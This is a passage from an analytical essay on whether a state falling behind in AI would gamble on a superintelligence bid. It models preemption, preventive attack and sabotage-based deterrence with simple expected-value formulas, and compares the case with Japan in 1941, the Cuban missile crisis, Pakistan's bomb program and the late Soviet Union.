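A bid for superintelligence should benefit from this kind of patience. The official described earlier gives one-fifth of her confidence to a 90 percent risk of losing control and the rest to a 2 percent risk. Her state is the mildly declining one from the earlier example, with a 30 percent chance of winning and a C of 2. Never bidding is worth 0.30, and bidding now is worth 0.26. If two years of research would show which risk figure is right, waiting and then bidding only if it is 2 percent has an expected value of 0.40.

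The state in steep decline has little to lose, so it has more reason to hurry. Bidding now is worth 0.16 to it, compared with 0.10 for never bidding. But waiting for the answer is worth 0.27 if its chance of winning stays at 30 percent. It should bid immediately only if the delay would cut that chance by more than half, to below about 14 percent.

Research is unlikely to answer the question so clearly, and waiting is worth less if the state learns less from it. If the state learned nothing by waiting and its system became no safer, any drop in the state's chance of winning would be a reason to gamble now.

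### The suicide region

Competition can also destroy the value of waiting. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are accelerating when real-options theory predicts delay for an investment this uncertain. He attributes this to fear of *preemption*, which in his model means a rival deploying AGI first.

Tan models two identical states. The first to deploy AGI pays an investment cost, I, and its system is safe with probability π. If the system is safe, it is worth V, and the other state gets a share, S. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss of D. More time for safety research raises π, but each extra year adds less than the one before. If the rate of learning were 0.2 a year, π would be 63 percent after five years and 86 percent after ten.

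A state would rather deploy first than let its rival do so once V exceeds

V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

But it expects to gain from deploying only once V exceeds

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

When V lies between these two thresholds, the state expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

With I = 1, π = 80 percent, D = 20, and S = 0, the state prefers to go first once AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 6.25. Doubling D to 40 raises the second threshold to 11.25 and leaves the first unchanged. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region, because D lowers the expected value of deploying but cancels out of the choice between leading and following.

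In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid a nuclear war, so the damage from such a war counts fully against striking. With the same numbers, the prize would have to exceed 6.25 before a first strike made sense.

Tan's result depends on what a state expects its rival to do. Suppose AGI is worth 4, which is inside the suicide region. Deploying is worth −1.8 and following is worth −4, so a state that is certain its rival is about to deploy should go first. But if both hold back, neither loses anything, and π improves while they wait. If holding back together is worth 0, a state should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 45 percent likely to go first. Tan has shown that states have a reason to deploy first when trust is very low, but not that they must race however bad the catastrophe would be.

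The model also implies that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, which follows if the disaster only persuades governments that D is larger. But an accident would probably also lower their confidence (π) that their own systems were safe. If π fell from 80 to 50 percent, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2, so some states would wait longer.

Making defeat tolerable is a more dependable remedy. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives at least 44 percent of the value of safe AGI. That is a lot to ask of a winner, and the promise to share would have to be credible.

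Tan's formulas assume equal states, so they don't directly describe a trailing state, which may have nothing ready to deploy. The revised version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers what would happen if the two states could monitor each other. A leading state that knew its rival was years from deployment could stop worrying about preemption and spend longer on safety. But near the end of the race, a trailing state that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system "in self-defense". Monitoring is therefore most useful early, and a trailing state is most dangerous late in the race if it already has a system that might work.

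### Attacking the leader instead of overtaking it

A state with a closing window can also make a *preventive attack*, using force now to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later. The targets could be data centers, chip factories, power supplies, AI models or the researchers themselves. Whether a state that is losing ground should attack is a separate question from whether the threat of attack could deter a bid for superintelligence.

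Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identify four things that affect the decision:

- how large and fast the expected shift in power is
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is closer to Copeland's account than to the fear that a losing state will lash out. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what it stood to lose, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to start a war based on a forecast.

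The revised study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* argues that the risk of such an attack grows if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for getting there first. Clark (2025), discussing the study in *Import AI 430*, concludes that teaching governments how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders have less to fear from falling behind because they can expect time to catch up, which weakens the case for attacking a rival and for gambling on superintelligence.

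Attacking a rival's AI projects would face several practical obstacles. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of RAND's critique of MAIM, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack.

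Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easier to disrupt, because data centers are too large and produce too much heat to hide underground easily, laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. The two assessments are partly about different things, since a state might be able to delay a rival by a few months with a cyberattack and still be unable to destroy its AI industry.

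An attack and a bid suit different states. A bid requires chips and researchers near the frontier, while an attack requires missiles, hackers or saboteurs. A successful bid could end the competition for good, but a successful attack only delays the rival. That delay is most useful to a state that expects its own position to improve, for instance because it is building chip factories. A bid also adds to the danger of losing control, while an attack that stops a rival's unsafe project reduces that danger but exposes the attacker to retaliation.

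For the steeply declining state in the earlier example, a bid for superintelligence is a mistake even with perfect safety if its chance of winning is below about 5 percent. Such a state can't sensibly gamble on winning the race, but it may still be able to interrupt it. This explains Hendrycks and Khoja's remark that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models.

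However, even a small risk of major war can outweigh the benefit of attacking. Suppose the steeply declining state has an even chance of stopping its rival. Success would raise the value of its future from 0.1 to 0.3, failure would lower it to 0.05, and a major war would be as bad as a loss of control, at −2. The attack is worth making only if the chance of a major war is below about 3.7 percent. Even if the state had nothing left to lose, the limit would be only 7.5 percent.

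A deniable cyberattack might stay within those limits, but an open attack on a nuclear power probably would not. Russia's leaders would choose outright war only if they believed that a rival's superintelligence would lead to something worse than defeat, or that the war would stay limited. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive, which gives them a reason to doubt that a rival's superintelligence would be worse than defeat.

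Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might instead choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and then putting the technology to better use. Attacking American laboratories would destroy the research it hoped to copy. The strategy requires China to believe that it would have time to follow and that the United States would not use its lead to stop it from catching up. A government that believes both has little reason to attack or to make its own bid for superintelligence.

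## Adding the threat of sabotage

A rival that would never start a war over AI might still threaten to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on such threats. A state that is already losing has less to lose by ignoring the threat than one that is doing well, so the threat could fail against the governments most tempted to gamble.

### How a threat changes the comparison

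Let E be the expected value of a bid that nobody interferes with. Suppose a rival disables the bid with probability q and leaves the state in a position worth S. The threatened bid is then worth

(1 − q)E + qS

The state does better to hold back if this is less than its fallback, L. Rearranging shows how likely sabotage must be to deter the bid:

q > (E − L)/(E − S)

The top of the fraction is what the state hopes to gain by bidding. The bottom is what a successful attack would take away.

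The two declining states from the earlier example each have a 30 percent chance of winning and a C of 2. If the risk of losing control, r, is 15 percent, both would bid without threats. The bid is worth 0.2 to the state in steep decline, whose fallback is 0.1, and 0.305 to the state in mild decline, whose fallback is 0.3.

| State | What sabotage does | S | Chance of sabotage needed to deter the bid |
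|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | Returns the state to its fallback | 0.1 | No chance is high enough |
| Steep decline | Leaves it where a failed bid would | 0.05 | Above 67% |
| Steep decline | Harms the country in other ways too | −0.2 | Above 25% |
| Mild decline | Leaves it where a failed bid would | 0.2 | Above 5% |

The 5 percent figure is sensitive to r, because the mildly declining state barely wants to bid when r is 15 percent. If r were 5 percent, the bid would be worth 0.395 to that state, and sabotage would have to be more than 49 percent likely to deter it. For the steeply declining state, the required likelihood would rise from 67 to 79 percent. Safer AI therefore makes bids harder to deter, though also less dangerous.

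### Denial, punishment and the fallback

*Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it likely to fail. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages it by threatening consequences worse than failure alone, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

Denial has little effect on the steeply declining state because it has so little to lose if it fails. To deter it, sabotage would have to cut its chance of winning from 30 percent to below 10 percent. For the mildly declining state, a cut to just under 29 percent would be enough.

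Punishment can deter a desperate state at much lower odds, but an S of −0.2 is worse than total defeat. A rival could threaten that much harm by wrecking the program in a way that also carried a 12 percent chance of a major war, if the war would be as bad as a loss of control. The rival would suffer in that war too, so the state might reasonably doubt the threat.

Improving a state's fallback does more to deter a bid than making the punishment harsher by the same amount. Suppose the leading state shared enough technology to raise the steeply declining state's fallback from 0.1 to 0.15, and would stop sharing if that state made a bid. The chance of sabotage needed to deter a bid would drop from 67 to 33 percent. To get the same result through punishment, a rival would have to lower S from 0.05 to −0.1, three times as large a change. But the help has to depend on restraint. If it continued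 even after a bid, so that L, F and S all rose by 0.05, the required chance would fall only to 63 percent.

### Whether sabotage costs more than giving up

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that even a believable threat would deter a bid, because a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. In the terms used here, their objection means that S equals L, so a state would have no reason to hold back even if sabotage were certain. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and try to answer it.

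The objection doesn't account for the chips, data centers and engineers that a state can put to ordinary uses if it stops voluntarily but might lose in an attack. That difference is enough to deter some states but not others. If sabotage would leave each state 0.05 below its fallback, a 9 percent chance of sabotage would deter the mildly declining state, but deterring the steeply declining state would take a two-in-three chance.

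David Abecassis of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that the threat of a delay is too weak to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that a rival will. The threat would therefore have to include broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

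Hendrycks and Khoja accept, for the sake of argument, that a rival might pursue superintelligence at all costs. They think threats would still be useful in three ways: through gradual escalation, by forcing the rival to spend on defenses, and by steering it toward safer methods.

Gradual escalation starts with mild interference, such as a cyberattack, which shows that the attacker is serious and leaves the target time to stop. A government that thought sabotage would probably fail might change its mind after a successful attack. But the bid may advance in the meantime. Suppose the steeply declining state's chance of winning had risen to 60 percent before the serious attacks began. The bid would be worth 0.35, and because the state had already spent much of the money, stopping might be worth only 0.07. The state would carry on unless sabotage was more than 93 percent likely to succeed. The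 RAND objection therefore becomes more accurate as a bid progresses, and escalation is most likely to work early.

A state that expects sabotage has to protect its data centers, networks and supply chains, which takes resources away from research even if no attack comes. Delaney adds that the time this takes could let a rival catch up. For a trailing state, it could let the leader get further ahead. Suppose the steeply declining state faces an 80 percent chance of sabotage, which is enough to deter it, and could reduce this to 50 percent by hardening its program. It should harden and bid only if the delay would leave it with more than a 20 percent chance of winning.

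Steering works by threatening some methods more than others. Suppose an intelligence recursion gives the steeply declining state its usual 30 percent chance of winning, with an r of 15 percent. A slower method, in which people check each step, gives it a 15 percent chance, with an r of 5 percent. Without threats, the recursion is worth 0.2 to the state and the slower method 0.17. If rivals would disable half of all recursions but only a tenth of slower projects, those values fall to 0.125 and 0.16, so the state prefers the slower method. It still bids, but the chance that it causes a disaster falls from 4.5 percent to 0.7 percent.

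This answers the RAND objection well because the threat can reduce the danger without deterring the bid. The answer works only if rivals can tell the methods apart from outside.

### Whether the attack would work

A threat also needs a realistic chance of success. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild a wrecked data center or move the training elsewhere. It could also spread the work over many sites or put it underground. A nuclear strike, by contrast, is almost certain to do terrible damage.

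Abecassis expects sabotage to slow AI projects without stopping them. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not yet seen this halt development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. Exercises are also weak evidence about what cyberweapons can do, since the organizers decide how well each attack works.

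Delaney later gave sabotage a better chance than the title of his article with Wildeford suggests. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives a 42 percent chance of a damaging attack, and about a 25 percent chance that the United States would also back down.

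These are one researcher's judgments about a bid by the leading state, but they give a rough sense of scale. A 42 percent chance of sabotage would deter the steeply declining state if it faced severe punishment, but not if it stood to lose only its program. This comparison assumes that a six-month delay would disable a bid, which it may not, so it may overstate how well sabotage deters.

Fear of retaliation might also deter the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to argue that vague threats can work, since no rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. That is weak evidence, because rivals may have had no good reason to try. If the warnings do deter attacks on the grid, they probably also deter attacks on American data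 centers, which makes threats to sabotage those data centers less credible.

Another objection, from Wildeford and Delaney, is that a victim might not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because the attacker wants to stop a project, not to retaliate. They are right that an anonymous attack can still stop a project. But gradual escalation is also supposed to communicate what the attacker will not accept, and an anonymous attack does that poorly.

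### Telling a bid from ordinary growth

Rivals can only sabotage a bid they notice. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that governments may rely too much on tracking chips, computing power and data centers, and could then miss better algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient ways of learning from data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing power than they expected. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and it could be spread over many laboratories.

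Arnold is equally worried about false alarms. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, American analysts might conclude that it was making a bid for superintelligence. A trailing state that takes the proposal's advice and tries to recover through AI diffusion could be mistaken for making such a bid too.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish states that hold back. Suppose such a state still suffers an attack with probability a, and that the attack leaves it in the same position, S, as the sabotage of a real bid. The condition for deterrence becomes

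q > [E − L + a(L − S)]/(E − S)

If a is 20 percent, the chance of sabotage needed to deter the steeply declining state rises from 67 to 73 percent when S is 0.05, and from 25 to 40 percent when S is −0.2. Harsh threats therefore depend more on good intelligence than mild ones do.

Rivals also have to decide what counts as a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an intelligence recursion as one red line. Abecassis thinks a recursion might move too quickly for rivals to identify and stop it. Developers could also automate their research gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line need not be precise. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" still constrain behavior, and governments can clarify their limits by talking to each other.

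Abecassis also argues that the original proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government may need those inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Abecassis would prefer a much earlier limit, on advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, because it would be easier to monitor.

An early limit would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, which could hurt a trailing state that was counting on them to recover. If the limit lowered the steeply declining state's fallback from 0.1 to 0.05 and changed nothing else, even the certainty of sabotage wouldn't deter it when S was 0.05. But the limit would also slow the leading state, making it less threatening, so the trailing state's fallback might improve overall.

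### Hiding, dispersing and hurrying

A government that expects sabotage can also keep its bid for superintelligence secret. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. But a secret program gets less outside scrutiny and may be more dangerous.

Suppose a 70 percent chance of sabotage deters the steeply declining state from an open bid. If it works in secret, the chance of sabotage falls to 10 percent, while r rises from 15 to 20 percent. The secret bid is worth about 0.14, so the state goes ahead. In this case, the threat of sabotage raises the chance that the state's bid causes a disaster from 4.5 percent, for an open bid without the threat, to 5.4 percent.

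Dispersing a program makes any single attack less damaging, but it could push rivals toward cruder weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. They consider that situation dangerously unstable.

A threatened state also has a reason to hurry. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that builds superintelligence before it is attacked could use it to block the attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the loser of an AGI race could not retaliate, unlike a state hit by a nuclear first strike. If so, rivals have to act before the bid succeeds, and a government might skip safety tests to shorten the period in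 which it is vulnerable.

These side effects help explain why experts give opposite advice about protecting data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a system of mutual threats is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Delaney therefore suggests that governments that favor such a system build data centers in remote places and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity.

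Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and defending AI facilities so that nobody can hope to gain by attacking them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict.

The choice depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one state could dominate the others. In that case, a bid for superintelligence would bring little advantage, and resilience to sabotage would remove a cause of war. But if AI that improves AI could give one state a decisive advantage within months, the same resilience would protect a reckless bid.

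### Whether a trailing state is easier to stop

Much of this debate is about possible Chinese sabotage of an American project. A trailing state's project would be easier to sabotage in some ways. The state has fewer chips and may have to concentrate them in a few places to train a competitive model, so an attacker would have fewer sites to hit. Its rivals could also cut off any chips it imports. A delay would also hurt it more, since a somewhat wider gap more than halved the trailing state's chance of winning in Roussel and colleagues' example.

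*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear program in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. All three targets were behind their attackers in nuclear technology. These cases show that stronger states do sabotage weaker ones, but they are poor evidence that sabotage works reliably, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

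A state that is behind in AI can still be hard to spy on. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because they have close ties to the government and Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal restrictions. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which gives outsiders some view of their progress, but a government planning a secret bid for superintelligence could withhold its best work.

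A defense of MAIM posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a model's weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft is mainly useful against the leader, since a leading state would gain little by stealing from a program behind its own.

The leading state may also see no need to attack until a trailing program has almost caught up. If rivals attack only when a bid is about to succeed, the many bids that would have failed anyway go unpunished. With S at −0.2, sabotage would then have to work 44 percent of the time, instead of 25 percent, to deter the steeply declining state. A trailing state's program is probably easier to wreck, but the threat is less convincing when the government is deciding whether to begin.

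### Bids that provoke war

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the belief that makes a bid for superintelligence attractive also makes it likely to provoke an attack. A government that thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage has a strong motive to race. If its rivals think so too, they will see the bid as a threat to their survival and may risk war to stop it, perhaps using only cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

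They apply this argument to the United States and see three ways in which an American bid might avoid a serious risk of war:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no race to win.
- The United States might hide how far it had got, which they consider unlikely because a project of that size uses so much energy, infrastructure and staff.
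- China might think it had a good chance of winning, which requires a dangerously close race.

Tight security doesn't solve the problem, because if China can't keep up by stealing American research, it has more reason to attack.

A trailing state's main rival, by contrast, may be confident of winning and so have no reason to attack. The rival would gain a reason if the trailing state's bid went well, so the trailing state would be in most danger once it had a realistic chance of success.

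The risk of war can reverse the case for a bid for superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that a bid carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. In the example, all these outcomes are equally bad, so the bid looks better. But if the bid had more than an 11 percent chance of provoking an equally bad war, the United States would do better to hold back.

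A trailing state might tolerate a higher risk of war. Suppose its rival has a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence unless the state gets there first. The state has a 30 percent chance of getting there first and, as before, a 10 percent risk of losing control if it does. If all the bad outcomes are still equally bad, the state should bid if the chance of provoking war is below about 27 percent. That is more than twice the risk of war that the United States would accept. The state's bid will probably fail, but if it holds back, its rival will probably build superintelligence. The threshold would be lower if the state's leaders thought war or loss of control was worse than defeat.

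Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence creates a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, both states get a payoff of 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do so. They propose an agreement that lets each state verify what the other is doing.

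The payoff of 10 for mutual restraint is too high for a state that expects to lose the ordinary competition. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to such a state, it would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent confident that its rival would too. If mutual restraint were worth less than 2, the state would race whatever its rival did. Verification wouldn't change that, because it can only show the state that its rival is keeping the agreement.

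A leading state could improve the fallback by making its own power less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to show it would not use a decisive advantage to violate a rival's sovereignty, while the rival decides whether to attack first. The leading state might arrange to suffer later if it broke its word, or accept a loss at once to show that it was sincere.

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Such a promise would reassure a state trying to recover through diffusion, but if its rival kept the promise, the threat of sabotage would no longer deter the state from making a bid. Better treatment alone would then have to deter it. With r at 15 percent, the steeply declining state's fallback would have to double from 0.1 to 0.2, through benefits it would lose if it made a bid.

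## Checking the reasoning against states that were losing

If the reasoning so far is right, a losing state will gamble when its fallback looks bad, its odds of success are fair, waiting would make things worse, and no threat is strong enough to deter it. Japan in 1941, the Soviet Union in 1962 and Pakistan after 1971 all took large risks to escape a weak position. The Soviet Union of the 1980s chose to retreat instead. It is the closest parallel to a state that trails in AI, because it was falling behind in computing.

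### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China for four years when its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands responded by freezing Japanese assets and cutting off oil. The United States had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, so Japan's armed forces had to start using up their reserves.

On 6 September 1941, Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, warned a conference held before the emperor that Japan's oil and other war materials were dwindling every day while American forces grew "at a fantastic tempo" (*Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, 1941). He thought that by the second half of 1942 Japan would find it difficult to oppose them.

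The balance of warships supported him. In late 1941 Japan's navy had about 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage, roughly what Japanese planners thought they needed to win a battle close to home. American shipyards were building so many ships that the planners expected the ratio to fall to about 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

Nagano gave Japan good odds in a single great naval battle, because Britain could spare few ships from the war in Europe and Japan could use land-based aircraft. But he told the conference that even a victory there would not end the war. The United States would probably settle into a long war and rely on its superior industry, and Japan had no means of invading it or breaking its will to fight. He proposed seizing strategic points and resource-rich areas at the start, then holding on. He had almost no estimate of the final outcome, which would depend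 mostly on the nation's total strength and on events elsewhere in the world.

Japan did have an alternative. The conference's decision, which survives in translation at the University of Virginia Law Library, put diplomacy first and war second. Fumimaro Konoe, then prime minister, wrote in a memoir included in the U.S. Congress hearings on Pearl Harbor that the points vital to Japan in a settlement under discussion that year included an end to the war in China and economic cooperation with America. Foreign Minister Teijiro Toyoda still saw room for an agreement on 12 October, according to the Japanese archive JACAR.

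The main obstacle was China, which Washington wanted Japanese troops to leave. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to give up what the army had fought for. He replaced Konoe as prime minister that month, and in November he told another conference that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. After an American note repeated the demand for withdrawal, the government formally chose war on 1 December, according to JACAR's *Data commentary*.

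Whether this was rational depends on which alternative to war counts as the fallback. Japan had no loss of control to fear, so r is 0. If losing the war would mean total defeat (F = 0), then under the earlier formula war is rational only if the chance of winning is greater than L, the value of the fallback. If slow strangulation under the embargo was worth 0.1, a chance of victory just above 10 percent would justify war. Japan's leaders made the gamble look reasonable by first ruling out a withdrawal from China. But if withdrawing would have brought back the oil and kept Japan independent and fairly strong, L might have been 0.5, and nothing in Nagano's speech suggests that Japan's chances were that good.

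Threats did little to restrain Japan's leaders. The United States had kept its Pacific fleet in Hawaii since 1940, partly to discourage a Japanese advance, and it used the oil embargo to press for a withdrawal. But the embargo worsened Japan's alternative to war and set a deadline, because its oil was running out, and the fleet gave Japan a target. Nagano already assumed that the war would be long, so he would have learned nothing from a warning that it would be. Controls on AI chips create less urgency than an oil embargo, because a country can keep using the chips it already has, while its oil is used up.

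### The Soviet missiles in Cuba

In the early 1960s the United States had four or five times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Khrushchev's boasts hid the Soviet Union's weakness until October 1961, when a widely publicized American speech revealed the real balance, as *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes.

An American first strike could now have destroyed much of the small Soviet force. The United States also had missiles in Turkey that could hit the Soviet Union within ten minutes, while missiles fired from Soviet territory needed twenty-five minutes to reach America. To narrow this gap quickly, Khrushchev decided to secretly move some of the Soviet Union's many shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach American cities. He also hoped they would deter an American invasion of the island. Historians still argue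 about how much each motive counted.

It isn't clear that the plan would have gained much. Prologue Magazine reports that Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, thought the missiles changed the strategic balance "not at all", although the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed.

Khrushchev could have waited instead of putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union could build long-range missiles at home, and by the early 1970s it had reached rough parity with the United States. Waiting would have left it vulnerable for several years, and it might have lost its Cuban ally. But its position was improving, and a state that is catching up should usually be patient. Khrushchev's gamble counts against the idea that only a state with a hopeless future will take a terrible risk.

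Khrushchev knew that putting missiles in Cuba was dangerous. JFK: The Last Speech, summarizing Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, describes a deliberate high-risk policy that he announced to the Soviet leadership in January 1962. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) concluded that in September and early October, as the missiles were going in, he revised his opinion of how the United States was likely to respond. President Kennedy publicly warned him in September not to put offensive missiles on the island, but Soviet ships had been carrying men and equipment there since July. To heed the warning, Khrushchev would have had to abandon a plan that was nearly complete.

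American leaders considered bombing the missile sites and invading Cuba, but settled on a naval blockade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove the American missiles from Turkey. The threat worked at a late stage, when threats should be weakest, but it came with an offer that made stopping better for the Soviet Union.

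Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. No plausible gain from the missiles could justify that much risk. If the chance was one in three, nuclear war had a C of 2, and the plan succeeded completely whenever war was avoided, the plan's expected value would still be 0, the same as total defeat. Khrushchev presumably thought the risk was much smaller when he began.

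### Pakistan after 1971

In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India, along with East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where more than half of its people lived. India had a larger army and economy, and Pakistani officers feared that it would soon have nuclear weapons as well. The political scientist C. Christine Fair quotes one of them, Major M. Zuberi, who expected a nuclear India to reduce his country to an "innocuous spectator".

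Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had wanted a Pakistani bomb for years. In 1965 he declared that Pakistan would match an Indian bomb "even if we have to eat grass or go hungry", which *Pakistan's Nuclearisation* quotes as proof of the country's determination. The generals who ran Pakistan did not share his enthusiasm, but the defeat discredited them and brought Bhutto to power. In January 1972, he gathered the country's leading scientists at Multan and told them to build a bomb, which he hoped to have within three years.

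Pakistan had few good alternatives. It could not match India's conventional forces, and its alliance with the United States had not saved East Pakistan. Hoodbhoy and Mian (2014), two physicists who campaign for disarmament, favor nuclear restraint and peace with India. They argue that the bomb brought costs and dangers to a country already suffering from poverty, insurgency and sectarian violence, but they admit that few Pakistanis agree with them.

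Pakistan's odds were better than those of a state that tries to build superintelligence from behind. Several countries had already made nuclear weapons, so scientists knew it was possible, and Pakistan could buy or steal much of the technology. It also didn't have to finish first. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan didn't test its own until 1998, although it could probably have assembled one by the late 1980s. A bomb can still deter a rival that got one many years earlier, but a superintelligence that arrives years late may be worth very little.

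Other countries tried hard to stop Pakistan's nuclear program. South Asia Times' *From Atoms for Peace to Nuclear Deterrence* lists economic sanctions, military threats and a refusal to sell Pakistan nuclear technology. *Pakistan's Nuclearisation* explains that Pakistan accepted layers of American sanctions because it believed its survival was at stake. Both accounts are sympathetic to the program and may exaggerate the country's resolve. The pressure was uneven. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but resumed it on a large scale two years later because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Journalists and historians have reported that India considered bombing the uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, but it never did.

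South Korea and Taiwan worked on nuclear weapons in the same period and stopped under American pressure. Both relied on the United States for their security and stood to lose that support if they continued. Pakistan had much less protection to lose. The contrast suggests that a threat works better against a state with a decent fallback, especially if the state can keep that fallback by showing restraint.

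### The Soviet Union in the 1980s

The Soviet economy grew quickly until the 1960s and then slowed for a quarter of a century. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) calculate in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy in the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985. The Soviet military consumed 15 to 20 percent of national output, at least four times the American share. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American factories made 8,668,000, about 170 times as many.

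Soviet commanders understood the military consequences. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984, believed that a new revolution in warfare was under way, based on advanced conventional weapons, which need good electronics. FitzGerald's *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (1987) analyzes this view. RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011) prints a journalist's recollection that Ogarkov told him in March 1983, "The Cold War is over, and you have won." That is one man's memory of a mostly off-the-record conversation, published decades later, but transcripts of Politburo meetings from the early 1980s are also full of worried remarks about the country's declining power.

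Some officers wanted to leap ahead. General Makhmut Gareev, Ogarkov's deputy, later described a plan to pour money and the best scientists into microelectronics, as the Soviet Union had done with nuclear weapons. Of the proposals in these four cases, this one most resembles a superintelligence bid, because a state that was behind in using a technology would have concentrated its effort on that technology's frontier.

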